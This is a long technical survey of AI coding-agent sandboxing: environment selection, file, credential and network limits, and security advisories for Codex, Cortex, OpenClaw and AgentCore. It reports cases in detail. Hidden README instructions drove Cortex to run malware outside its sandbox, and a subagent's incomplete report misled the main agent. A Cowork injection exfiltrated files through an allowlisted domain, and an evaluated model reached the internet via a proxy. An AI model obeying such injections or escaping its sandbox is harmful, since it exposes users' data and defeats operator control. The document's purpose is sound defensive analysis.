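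Read literally, the field breaks the selection rule, because changing an argument changes the environment. But a fixed list can give the same control as separate tool names. Let *L*(*a*) be the set of IDs that the operator's policy allows for action *a* in the current session. When the model requests action *a* with ID *i*, the runtime calculates:

*e* = registry(*i*) if *i* is in *L*(*a*); otherwise, refuse the call.

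This is equivalent to registering a separate tool for every permitted pair of action and environment, such as "run_tests_on_build_machine". The pair (*a*, *i*) replaces the action name in the rule. The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot add IDs to the list or change what an existing ID refers to, and no other argument can change the environment's files, credentials or network access.

| What the model can set | Compatible with the selection rule? |
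|---|---|
| A tool name tied to one environment | Yes, because the operator wrote down the pair |
| An ID from a list specific to the action | Yes, if the runtime refuses every other ID |
| An ID from one list shared by all actions | Only if the operator has approved every combination |
| An ID defined in a file that the agent can edit | No, because the agent can change where the ID leads |
| A host name or network address of its own | No, because it can name a machine that nobody reviewed |

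A shared list is the easiest to set up, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because it allows every action in every listed environment, like the twelve-pair interface in the earlier example. If the list includes the unprotected host, the model can send any command there, even though the runtime fixed the list.

Separate permissions for each environment limit the damage from choosing the wrong one. In the post's main example, the agent can write to a staging server, which developers use for trials, but only read from production. If the model sends an edit to production by mistake, the sandbox should reject it. These permissions don't prevent leaks through the model's context. Production has no network access but staging has some, so the model could still carry customer records from production to staging.

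In the alpha feature, the runtime sent calls to MCP tools to the default environment, whatever ID the model supplied. The rule permits this, since the ID had no effect. But a call meant to change something on staging could have changed the default environment instead, and the terminal interface didn't yet show the user which environment was active. Refusing any call whose ID the runtime could not honour would have been safer.

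If an agent's list of environments can change during a session, the runtime needs another check. Anthropic writes that in Managed Agents, "brains can pass hands to one another", so an agent could gain an environment it did not start with. Under Dennis and Van Horn's limit, a program can pass on only rights it already has, but a manipulated agent with production access could still hand that access to an agent that doesn't need it. To follow the selection rule, the runtime would also have to check each transfer against the operator's policy. Anthropic's article doesn't describe the conditions for a transfer.

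### The costs of keeping them apart

When the runtime and the sandbox are separate services, either can fail while the other keeps running. Customers who supply their own environment to OpenAI must start it, reconnect it, save any files they need, and confirm that no command is pending before shutting it down. If the program that handles custom tools becomes unavailable, the agent can be left waiting for a result. *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends Anthropic's hosted service for most enterprises and tells those that self-host to assign engineers to setup and maintenance.

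Files also become harder to manage, because the runtime no longer shares a disk with the code. Anthropic's self-hosted environments reject any session with an attached file or GitHub repository, so customers have to put those inputs in place themselves. OpenAI's snapshots leave out the contents of mounted storage, and a sandbox restored from a snapshot has to reconnect to that storage.

Keeping a second copy complicates permissions for Anthropic's memory stores, which are collections of notes that agents keep between sessions. The worker downloads a copy of the store and synchronises any changes. If the store is read-only, the worker's editing tools block writes to the copy and the worker sends nothing back to Anthropic. A shell command can still change the local copy, and later tool calls in the session will read the altered note until that note next changes in the store. A worker that crashes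 can also leave its copy behind for the customer to delete.

The model also loses flexibility, because it can't move a job to a machine the operator never registered, even when that machine is the obvious place for it. Before the multi-environment feature, a Codex user who wanted to fix two services that needed separate environments had to open two sessions and explain the task in each. Designers added fields such as environment_id to address this inconvenience, so they will probably keep feeling pressure to give the model more choice.

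Anthropic warns against building assumptions about a model's weaknesses into the runtime. It had added a mechanism to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending tasks early as its context filled up, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need it. The same argument could be used against fixed environments, but it is weaker against limits on authority. A more capable model should make better choices about where to work, but it can also do more with access it should not have, and it can still follow a malicious instruction. Anthropic reasons similarly about credentials. It prefers to keep them out of the sandbox rather than guess how little a model could do with a restricted credential.

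### How far a design document can be trusted

A published interface is evidence of how a runtime is structured. If none of the tools accepts a host name, the model has no direct way to request a host. Developers can also see from the resolution order in the Agents SDK which settings take priority, and plan around it.

But descriptions can be incomplete or out of date. *Scaling Managed Agents* says a container starts only when a tool call needs it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, published in June, says the environment starts while the model reasons, although sessions that never run a tool still don't start one. The service may have changed, or one of the accounts may be simplified, so a reader can't tell from the articles exactly what triggers a new container.

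The code may also fail to enforce a boundary that the document describes. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface that editors and other client programs use to control Codex. The client sets the working directory and sandbox policy when it starts a conversation. The interface also has a method that runs user-initiated commands outside the sandbox with full access. This method is meant only for the user, but the document can't prove that tool calls and sandboxed programs are unable to reach it. Because the code is open source, outsiders can look for such a path, which they can't do for a hosted service whose code is private.

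Customers of a hosted service can still check whether it follows the selection rule by varying a call's arguments and recording where each call runs. If the environment stays the same, the result covers only the values they tried, and a working directory or file path has too many possible values to test them all.

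## Published designs: limits on files, credentials and network access

The runtime's choice of execution environment means little until the runtime also fixes what code can reach there. In the selection rule, *e* stood for the whole environment. Written out, it is four lists:

*e* = (*R*, *W*, *K*, *N*)

*R* is the set of files that code can read, *W* the set it can write, *K* the set of credentials it can use, and *N* the set of network destinations it can contact. An agent that can edit one of these sets can loosen a strict environment without leaving it.

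The open-source program Sandbox Runtime enforces the file and network lists in two products. Anthropic wrote it for Claude Code, which usually runs on a developer's own computer. GitLab, whose platform stores and builds software projects, uses it for agents that run unattended on build machines.

### Which files the agent can read and write

Sandbox Runtime starts a program under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The restrictions also cover every program the first one starts, so a package manager launched by a script can't write anywhere the script can't. Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code after finding that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Permission requests fell by 84% once commands could run in the sandbox largely without approval.

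By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the working directory and its subfolders, but Anthropic's documentation says they can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Programs load libraries and settings from all over a disk, so limiting reads to a short list of folders would break many of them. But as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a folder missing from the list of denied directories can go unnoticed. The cloud credentials that Claude leaked in Anthropic's phishing exercise were in an ordinary file in the employee's home directory, so such a list protects them only if it includes that folder.

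GitLab runs each automated agent task, which it calls a flow, as a job on a machine called a runner. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox blocks reads only from the folder that normally holds SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. The flow can write to the working directory and to `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files. Blocking reads from only one folder is more reasonable in a job's container, which should hold little besides the project and its build tools, than on a laptop, where it would offer little protection. GitLab also gives the sandbox only the environment variables that its platform and Git need. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed opening `/tmp` partly because models tend to write there anyway. It described the risk as low because the folder lasts only as long as the job.

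Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, restricts reading more tightly. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only its own settings folder and the workspace folder the user selects. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The software that checks a path against these rules must first work out where the path leads, because a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside an approved folder can lead outside it.

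### Keeping the agent away from its own settings

GitLab's runner writes the sandbox's settings to a file before the flow starts. Sandbox Runtime then permits a write to a path *p* only if

*p* ∈ allowWrite and *p* ∉ denyWrite

so a denial always wins. The directory that holds the settings file is already outside the two places where a flow can write. GitLab denies it by name as well, which keeps the settings safe if someone later adds more writable folders. Sandbox Runtime also has a mandatory set of denials for common escape routes, as Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* notes.

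In general, *W* must not contain any file that determines *R*, *W*, *K* or *N*. This is hard for coding products because they often keep configuration in the project folder, where an outsider can supply it. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A stranger could add a hook (a command that runs automatically) to the settings file, and it would run on the computer of anyone who opened the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code now reads and runs nothing from the project's configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt.

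GitLab's project settings have a slower version of the same problem. A file named agent-config.yml sets the container image for a project's flows, any extra network destinations, and a setup script. A flow can edit its own copy of the file, but GitLab reads the file only from the project's default branch, so the edit has no effect until someone merges it there. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* explains that the setup script runs outside the sandbox, with the access tokens of whoever triggers the flow. A bad change to the script would therefore run with that user's authority, no matter who wrote it. GitLab advises project owners to protect the default branch and to require approval from named reviewers for changes to this file.

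An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still cause harm by writing a file that a trusted program outside later loads, even if that file has nothing to do with the sandbox's settings. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw, according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* (2026). For example, an agent may edit a build script inside the sandbox that a developer then runs outside with full rights. File rules can protect the files that an editor or Git runs automatically, but not the rest, because a coding agent's job is to write code that somebody will run. A person has to review that code before it runs.

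Local sandboxes differ in whether anyone can change the limits during a run. In nono, an open-source tool, the limits last for the life of the process, as Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix*, explains that NVIDIA's OpenShell fixes file and process rules when it creates a sandbox but lets operators replace the network rules while the agent works. This lets a security team block a site without interrupting a task, but the agent must not have access to the command that changes the rules. Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, compares nono and OpenShell with Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox for Kudelski Security.

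Microsoft (2026) has begun building these limits into Windows. It introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June and released the finished version on 7 October. A developer lists the resources an agent needs in a configuration file, and MXC translates the list into the controls that the chosen container supports. The containers range from a restricted process to an experimental microVM. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes the principle as not letting an agent set the boundaries of its own execution.

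### Three ways to give an agent a credential

File rules control what a process can do on one machine, but a credential gives access to other machines, and anyone who copies it can often use it from anywhere.

The simplest design puts credentials in the sandbox, often in an environment variable. The first version of Managed Agents left credentials within reach of generated code, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic notes that the attacker could then use those credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

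A narrowly scoped token, such as one that only allows reading one repository for an hour, limits the damage its holder can do. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation but objects that it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". To choose the scope, an operator has to foresee the harmful uses of every permission the token grants. For example, an operator might restrict an agent to proposing changes to a project without realizing that each proposal starts a build job with wider access, which the agent could exploit. Even if the operator correctly judges that one model can't find such a route, its successor might.

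The argument is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox, but limiting what they permit is still useful. In Cowork, Anthropic itself keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for that session. The token can become invalid without affecting the user's login.

A credential broker keeps credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to approved requests, so the agent can use them without ever having a copy.

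| Arrangement | What a manipulated agent can do during the session | What an attacker can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the sandbox | Anything the secret allows | Use a copy from anywhere until someone revokes it |
| Narrow token in the sandbox | Anything within the token's scope | Use a copy within that scope until it expires |
| Credential broker | Anything the broker accepts | Nothing with the credential, because the agent had no copy to leak |

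### One request through Anthropic's vault

Managed Agents has a broker for tools that connect through MCP. Suppose an employee wants an agent to summarise a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service:

1. Before the session, the company's application stores the employee's Slack token in a credential vault. It gives the vault's ID to Anthropic when it starts the session.
2. The model requests the Slack tool for reading a channel. The request contains the tool's name and arguments, but no credential.
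3. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to fetch the matching Slack credential from the vault.
5. The proxy calls the Slack server with that credential. The result comes back without it, and the runtime passes the result to the model.

The runtime never receives the Slack token, so a bug in the runtime can't print it into a log or the model's context. The vault can also renew an expiring token automatically, and a running session switches to the new one.

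But a credential stored in a vault keeps all its permissions. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the security blogger hi120ki reviewed the public beta and found no way to narrow a credential inside the vault. If the Slack token permits both reading and posting, a manipulated agent can post. To prevent this, the operator has to request a read-only token from Slack or forbid the agent to use the posting tool. Narrow scopes therefore still matter with a broker, because they limit what the agent can do through it.

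Each session must also use the right vault. hi120ki noticed that everyone in a workspace shares its vaults, and gives an example in which Alice and Bob have each stored a token for the note-taking service Notion. If Bob starts a session with the ID of Alice's vault, the agent reads and edits Alice's notes for him. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because the credential and session are valid but nothing has checked whether Bob may use Alice's account. hi120ki's fix is a separate interface that identifies each user at login and looks up their vault, so users never supply a vault ID. This applies the selection rule to *K*, since the credentials depend on the user's identity, which the host has established for itself.

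### Whether sandboxed code can read the Git token

Anthropic handles Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, separately. When a sandbox starts, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the project, then adds the token to the "local git remote", the project's record of where its main copy is. Code in the sandbox can then fetch and send changes "without the agent ever handling the token itself".

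An agent that never handles a token might still be able to read it. Git normally stores a remote's address as plain text in the project's configuration, so if the address contains a token, any program that can read the project can read the token too. The remote could instead point to a proxy, another broker, that adds the token outside the sandbox. Anthropic's post doesn't specify which of these it uses. A proxy would fit Anthropic's stated aim of making tokens unreachable from where generated code runs, but the word "wired" sounds more like a token in the address. hi120ki repeats Anthropic's description and concludes that sandboxed code cannot reach credentials, but doesn't report a test.

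A customer could check whether the code can read the token by starting a session with a disposable repository and looking at the remote's address and Git's credential settings. Until someone publishes such a check, it is safer to assume that the code can read the token and to limit the token to one repository. That limit is worthwhile in any case, because code that can push to a repository can damage it without reading the token.

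Some sandbox providers for Managed Agents place the broker at the network boundary. Generated code sends an ordinary request without a key, and Anthropic says Vercel's firewall adds the key as the request leaves. Cloudflare offers something similar. This saves developers from writing a special tool for each service, which MCP would require. But the boundary must decrypt an encrypted request to insert the key, so it can read everything the agent sends to that service.

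### Allowlists and what they leave open

Claude Code's sandbox controls network traffic through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't reconfigure it. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist of permitted domains and blocks all network access by default. OpenShell also denies any connection that its policy doesn't declare, and Docker's sandboxes can use a policy that blocks everything except the hosts an operator names. Managed Agents and Vercel allow broad internet access by default, and customers have to restrict it themselves.

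GitLab allows a flow to contact four kinds of destination without any configuration: the job's own machine, the machine hosting its container, the customer's GitLab site, and the service that runs the agent. Most software projects need to reach other sites to download their dependencies, so GitLab offers a list of more than 150 recommended domains, which is off by default. The list includes public package registries, code-hosting sites and all of Amazon's S3 storage addresses. Anyone with an Amazon account, including an attacker, can create a storage area under such an address. GitLab warns that the listed sites could be used to send out stolen data.

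In GitLab, an administrator can let projects extend the network rules or only tighten them. In the flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's allowed domains to the administrator's list. In the strict mode, it ignores those domains but still applies any extra restrictions the project sets. The strict mode is safer when an agent can propose changes to the project's settings, because a bad merge can't widen the agent's access to outside domains.

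Another setting opens every Unix socket, a channel that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. It deserves the same caution as a long list of domains, because a program at the other end of a socket may have file permissions or a network connection that the sandbox lacks. GitLab recommends the setting only for trusted environments.

Checking only the destination leaves a large gap, because one domain can offer many functions. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's account key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist. Every isolation mechanism had worked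 as designed.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a capability grant, since it permits every function that the domain offers. Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities recorded which uses of a resource were allowed, but a domain name alone does not. To add that restriction, Anthropic now uses a proxy that intercepts traffic to its servers and passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Unlike Claude Code's proxy, this one runs inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' and a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine.

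OpenShell's rules can be more specific than a list of domains. One policy that Vaughan reproduces lets a particular program contact GitHub's API, but only with request types intended for reading. This prevents most changes to data on GitHub, but it doesn't fully prevent leaks, because a read request can carry private text in its URL.

### Services that lend their own connections

A permitted service may also have access to places that the sandbox can't reach. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation reached the internet through a package proxy, a server that fetches software packages for other machines. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes from this case that a workload able to take over an allowlisted destination can reach everything that destination can.

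Suppose a sandbox's network allowlist, *N*, contains only a package proxy. An agent that takes control of the proxy can contact whatever the proxy can, which might be five package registries or the whole internet. The length of the allowlist is therefore a poor measure of what the agent can reach, and whoever reviews it also has to find out what each listed service can contact.

GitLab recommends four repairs:

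- Block the parts of the proxy that a build never uses, such as its administration pages and the function that exchanges an old access token for a new one.
- Restrict the proxy's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Watch its traffic, which is normally monotonous, for long connections, large outgoing transfers and calls to administrative functions.
- Treat every internal service that untrusted code can contact as though it faced the public internet.

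The second repair limits the damage most because it works even if the agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about. It also doesn't change the agent's own permissions, so builds continue as before. The fourth repair is much more work. Companies often protect internal services lightly because only trusted machines can contact them, and an agent's sandbox is no longer a trusted machine.

Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* lists other ways in which network limits fail. For example, a sandbox that seems disconnected may still be able to look up domain names, or the policy and the proxy may interpret the same host name differently. Vercel sells a sandbox firewall, so it has an interest in emphasising the problem, but one of the failures it lists occurred in Sandbox Runtime.

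### What happens when the sandbox can't start

Sonatype's *CVE-2025-66479* records that before version 0.0.16, Sandbox Runtime did not properly enforce its network limits when an operator listed no allowed domains, and code could make requests outside the sandbox. An empty list, presumably meant to block all network access, therefore gave less protection than a list with one domain. Anthropic has fixed the bug, and GitLab requires a later version, 0.0.20, for customers who build their own container images.

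GitLab deliberately made a similar choice. Its sandbox needs Sandbox Runtime in the container image, a runner to execute the job, and permission to create the operating-system compartments that isolate it. If Sandbox Runtime was missing or couldn't create those compartments, the flow still ran, without file or network limits, and could contact anything its runner could. GitLab said it did this to keep flows working. The job log contained a warning, but people have little reason to read the log of a job that succeeded.

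GitLab 19.6 added a setting named "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job that can't start the sandbox fails. The owner of a top-level group or the administrator of a self-managed installation can turn it on for all the projects underneath, and no project can turn it off in its own configuration file. If the setting is not turned on, flows still run without the sandbox when it can't start.

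Even with the setting on, GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for every project. It checks for the Sandbox Runtime command in the job, but a project that supplies its own container image or setup script decides which program runs under that name, so GitLab can't be sure that the program isolates anything. In Anderson's terms, the mechanism is not tamper-proof, because the people and agents it restricts can influence one of its parts. For jobs without a sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the runner or an equivalent network rule. The firewall would also help here, since a project's container image can't replace it.

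Operators can also turn protection off to find out what an agent needs, then forget to turn it back on. MXC has one mode that blocks forbidden operations, another that blocks and records them, and a permissive mode that records them but lets them through. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi sur votre* explains that the permissive mode lets developers see what an agent uses before they tighten its rules. If a developer forgets to switch modes before release, the agent will work normally and MXC will block nothing, although Windows' other protections will still apply.

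Designers keep building exceptions because failing closed is inconvenient. In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine with the code. No program outside could grant an exception, but any startup failure made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can still talk to the user and help diagnose the fault when the machine doesn't start. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. The virtual machine's limits no longer cover those servers, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

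## Security advisories: when the model could choose its own environment

Between September 2025 and April 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed flaws in four agent products where the model's output or the agent's permissions helped determine where code ran. Three of the flaws have a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The versions and scores below come from two entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* and *CVE-2026-42434 Detail* (2026), and from Snowflake's *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* (2026).

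| Product | Affected versions | First repaired version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | 0.39.0 | 8.6 |
| Snowflake's Cortex Code CLI | All before 1.0.25 | 1.0.25 | 8.3 |
| OpenClaw | 2026.4.5 and later, before 2026.4.10 | 2026.4.10 | 8.7 |
| Starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore | Not specified | None; AWS added a warning | No score |

Snowflake's score uses an older edition of the scale than the other two, so the small differences mean little.

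### Codex CLI: a working directory that moved the boundary

OpenAI intended Codex's sandbox to let commands write only inside the folder where the user started the session. The model sets the working directory for each shell request. In the affected versions, Codex could use that directory as the root of the writable area, so the model could gain write access to a folder by setting it as a command's working directory.

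Codex was meant to allow writes only in the folder where the user started the session and its subfolders, but the flawed code could instead allow writes in the directory named in the model's request and everything under it. If a user opened Codex in one project and the model asked to run a search from the home directory, every other project there could become writable too. A well-behaved model could have widened its own access this way by accident.

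Miggo's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a machine-written analysis from a security company, traces the flaw to a single variable that set both the directory where the command started and the sandbox's boundary. The patch uses a separate variable for each, so the command can still start where the model asks, but Codex calculates the boundary from the user's session. According to OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's advisory, the patched code also canonicalises the boundary's path, meaning that it resolves any links or shortcuts to the real location. Users of the Codex extension for code editors needed version 0.4.12 for the fix.

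The sandbox still blocked network access, which made it harder to send stolen files out directly. But Anthropic argues that file and network isolation depend on each other, because an agent that can write anywhere can often escape the sandbox and then use the network. For example, it could add code to a file that the user's shell runs at startup, and that code would run outside the sandbox the next time the user opened a terminal.

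### Cortex Code CLI: a flag and a missing prompt

Cortex Code is a coding agent from Snowflake, a company that hosts databases for businesses. Its sandbox confines shell commands, but some legitimate commands need the network or files outside it. The model can therefore set a flag to request that a command run outside the sandbox, and Snowflake intended the user to approve each such command.

PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes how this failed. In the security company's test, a user asked Cortex about an open-source project whose README contained hidden instructions that led the model to request a harmful command and set the flag. Cortex split each command into its parts and skipped the approval prompt if every part was on a list of safe commands. It did not check commands nested inside one kind of shell expression, so it ran the harmful command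 outside the sandbox without asking the user.

Snowflake had relied on the prompt to make the flag safe. Once the checker could be fooled into skipping the prompt, the flag gave the model a way out of the sandbox. PromptArmor's script then found the login tokens that Cortex had stored and used them to copy and delete the user's database tables. In one run, the main agent started a subagent (a helper agent), which started a second subagent that ran the command. The report that reached the main agent left this out, so the main agent warned the user not to run a command that had already run.

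PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, three days after Cortex Code's release, and Snowflake released a fix on 28 February. Snowflake's CVE record classifies the error as faulty checking of command syntax. The flag remains, and Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* says that by default the agent can still ask to run a command on the host and Cortex prompts the user for approval. Users can turn such requests off, and PromptArmor notes that the equivalent setting would have prevented the sandbox escape.

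### OpenClaw: a command sent to another machine

OpenClaw can send commands to remote machines, called nodes. A sandboxed agent's commands were supposed to stay in its sandbox, but in the affected versions the agent could name a node in the request's host argument and OpenClaw would send the command there. Because the command never entered the sandbox, a stronger sandbox would not have stopped it.

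GCVE's *GHSA-736R-JWJ6-4W23* (2026) lists 2026.4.5 as the first affected version, which suggests a change in that release introduced the error. The repaired version refuses to send a sandboxed agent's commands to remote nodes. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.4.5 &lt; 2026.4.10* (2026) classifies the flaw as incorrect authorisation. The node was a valid destination, but OpenClaw hadn't properly checked whether the agent was allowed to use it.

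The published severity ratings differ on the kind of damage and which systems it would affect. VulnCheck assumes serious harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system, but no harm to other systems. The rating in GCVE's record is based on harm to integrity alone, but on other systems as well as the vulnerable one. In practice the damage would depend on the node, since a spare laptop holds much less of value than a server with production credentials.

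### AgentCore: permission to use every interpreter

AgentCore is a service for running agents on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the starter toolkit for deploying agents there creates a role (a set of permissions that a program takes on) whenever the developer doesn't supply one. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines this default role. Unit 42 also found separate flaws in how AgentCore isolates code from the network.

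AgentCore agents run code in services called code interpreters. Each interpreter has its own role, so code runs with the interpreter's permissions, not the agent's. The default agent role let an agent use every code interpreter in the AWS account, whereas least privilege would have limited it to the ones it needed.

Suppose a company has ten agents, and each needs its own interpreter. The operator wants to allow only those ten pairings, but the default role allows all 100 (10 × 10). If the payroll agent's interpreter can read salary records, a manipulated customer-service agent could read them too by sending code to that interpreter, which would make the interpreter a confused deputy.

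The role also let an agent start any other agent, download any container image in the account, and read or alter any agent's stored memory if it knew the memory's ID. Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found such an ID inside. Unit 42 bases its claim about code interpreters on the text of the permissions and doesn't report a completed attack. To carry one out, an attacker would first have to compromise an agent, and the account would need to contain an interpreter with more access than that agent.

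Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation rather than issuing a patch, and told Unit 42 that the default roles "should never be used in a production system". The warning is a weak fix because the toolkit creates the default role when the developer hasn't chosen one. AWS now recommends a newer tool for new projects. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* includes no permission to use code interpreters, but it still lets an agent download any container image in the account's region.

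### A request treated as a decision

In all four products, the runtime accepted whatever environment the agent requested. A runtime can instead refuse any environment that the operator's policy doesn't permit, for example by checking the requested environment ID against a fixed list.

OpenClaw accepted a host that the agent's sandbox policy ruled out. Cortex had a check, but a command that it parsed incorrectly could turn the check off. Codex calculated part of the environment directly from the request. AgentCore fits this pattern less closely because AWS did check the agent's permissions. However, the default role permitted every interpreter, so only the agent's choice determined which one ran the code.

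The Codex error was probably the hardest to spot in advance. A reviewer looking for dangerous arguments would notice a flag that disables the sandbox or a field that specifies a machine, but could miss a working directory because it looks harmless and almost every shell tool accepts one. It is better to start from the sandbox's limits on files, credentials and network access and trace each limit back to the values that set it, because any of those values that the model can write is a potential flaw, even if it looks harmless.

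Codex's repair also appears stronger than Snowflake's. Codex no longer uses the directory the model chooses to set the sandbox boundary, so that choice should not move the boundary. Snowflake fixed its checker but kept the flag, so a new mistake in the checker could again let commands run outside the sandbox.

Developers disagree about whether a flag that lets the model disable its sandbox is a vulnerability. Anthropic documents Claude Code's flag as a feature, but an advisory reproduced by Miggo treats the equivalent flag in OpenClaude, another coding agent, as a vulnerability. OpenClaude let the model set the flag, and its default settings allowed the flag to take effect. The advisory rates this combination as critical because the project's threat model treats the model as untrusted. However, the accompanying test covers only the function that decides whether to apply the sandbox, so it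 doesn't show whether a user would still have had to approve the command.

### Why lists of safe commands are fragile

Cortex compared commands with a list to decide whether to ask the user for approval, as many other agents do. Such lists save users from approving every harmless command. But they are reliable only if the runtime interprets a command exactly as the shell will and accounts for everything each listed program can do. Shells have many ways to put one command inside another, and Cortex missed one of them.

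Even a correctly parsed command can be dangerous. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) describes a second Codex flaw, which OpenAI patched in version 0.95.0 in February 2026. Codex had a list of Git commands that it ran outside the sandbox without approval because they normally only display information. One of them also had an option to write its output to a file, and Codex didn't check for it. An agent could use that option to change the project's Git settings so that an attacker's program ran when the user later reviewed their changes.

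Fogel suggests rejecting risky options or taking Git off the list. Rejecting options keeps the list convenient, but someone has to study every option of every listed program and check again when a program adds new ones. Taking Git off the list is safer but leads to more prompts. Willison (2026), in *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, distrusts these lists altogether. He would rather assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and limit the process with a sandbox outside the agent.

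A list is safer if the runtime sandboxes anything it can't confidently interpret. Claude Code lets users name commands that should always run outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, every command in a combined request must match the list, and some constructions, including commands nested in certain ways, keep the whole request sandboxed. A parsing failure there usually just inconveniences the user. But a user can still list a command that is too broad. If a listed program takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and have the program carry out the new instructions with the user's full access.

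Designers also can't rely on the model to refuse. The company that screened Fogel's report for OpenAI couldn't reproduce the attack at first, because the model refused to follow the hidden instruction. PromptArmor's attack on Cortex worked about half the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.5, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 87.5%. Real attempts may not be independent, but an attacker can plant the same text in many projects and needs only one of them to work.

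### Why a model sometimes needs to ask

Forbidding all requests for wider access would be a simple way to prevent these errors, but some legitimate work would fail. Claude Code has a setting that does this by ignoring the model's flag. Some developer tools are incompatible with the sandbox, and others need a server or folder that nobody thought to include in the policy. These problems often appear first in an error message sent to the model. If the model can't request an exception, the user has to run the command by hand or change the settings, and a frustrated user may turn the sandbox off for everything.

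The request can be much narrower than permission to leave the sandbox. If a build needs to write to one extra folder, the runtime can add that folder to *W* and leave *R*, *K* and *N* alone. Anthropic recommends this over running the whole tool outside the sandbox. Devin, another coding agent, lets users grant write access to a particular location during a session, and the sandbox then includes it for later commands. An operator can also set a rule that hides a path from sandboxed commands, and a user who hurriedly approves a read during the session can't expose that path to them.

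### When approval is a real check

Approval protects the user only if the runtime asks every time it should. In Claude Code, who approves a command outside the sandbox depends on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | Who approves the command |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user, in a prompt labelled "unsandboxed" |
| Auto | A separate classifier model |
| Don't ask | Nobody; Claude Code refuses it |
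| Bypass permissions | Nobody; Claude Code runs it |

These are Anthropic's defaults for interactive sessions, and an earlier approval can override them. If a user has written a rule that allows a command, that rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The user may have meant only to allow the command where it normally runs. A runtime should ask separately for permission to run a command and permission to run it outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a user can add a rule that requires a prompt whenever the model sets the flag, and this rule takes priority over the one that allows the command.

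The person approving a command also needs to know what will run and where. Claude Code's label helps show where. Showing what will run is harder, because a prompt can show a command's text but not the contents of every file the command will load. If the user approves running a script outside the sandbox and the agent can still edit it, the agent can change what runs after the approval. The runtime could prevent this by copying the script before requesting approval and running the copy. The user also needs this information before the command runs. In PromptArmor's test, Cortex's main agent reported the malicious command only after it had run.

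Anthropic warns that frequent prompts make people less attentive, so requests to leave the sandbox should be rare enough to stand out. This is one reason to let ordinary sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Even an attentive user may not understand a long shell command, and a user an attacker has already fooled will approve the attacker's request. An operator can better protect the most sensitive files and credentials with a limit that no approval can override.

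The agent and the project it works on must not be able to change the approval rules. In Claude Code, a project's settings file could re-enable requests to leave the sandbox after the user had disabled them, until Anthropic changed this in version 2.1.285. According to Snowflake's documentation, project settings in Cortex take priority over the user's. The documentation lists files that sandboxed commands can never change. The project's settings file isn't on that list, and it is in the folder where commands can write. Unless Cortex protects the file in some other way, an agent could edit it and undo the user's choice. Snowflake lets administrators enforce a sandbox policy centrally, which is the safer option for a company.

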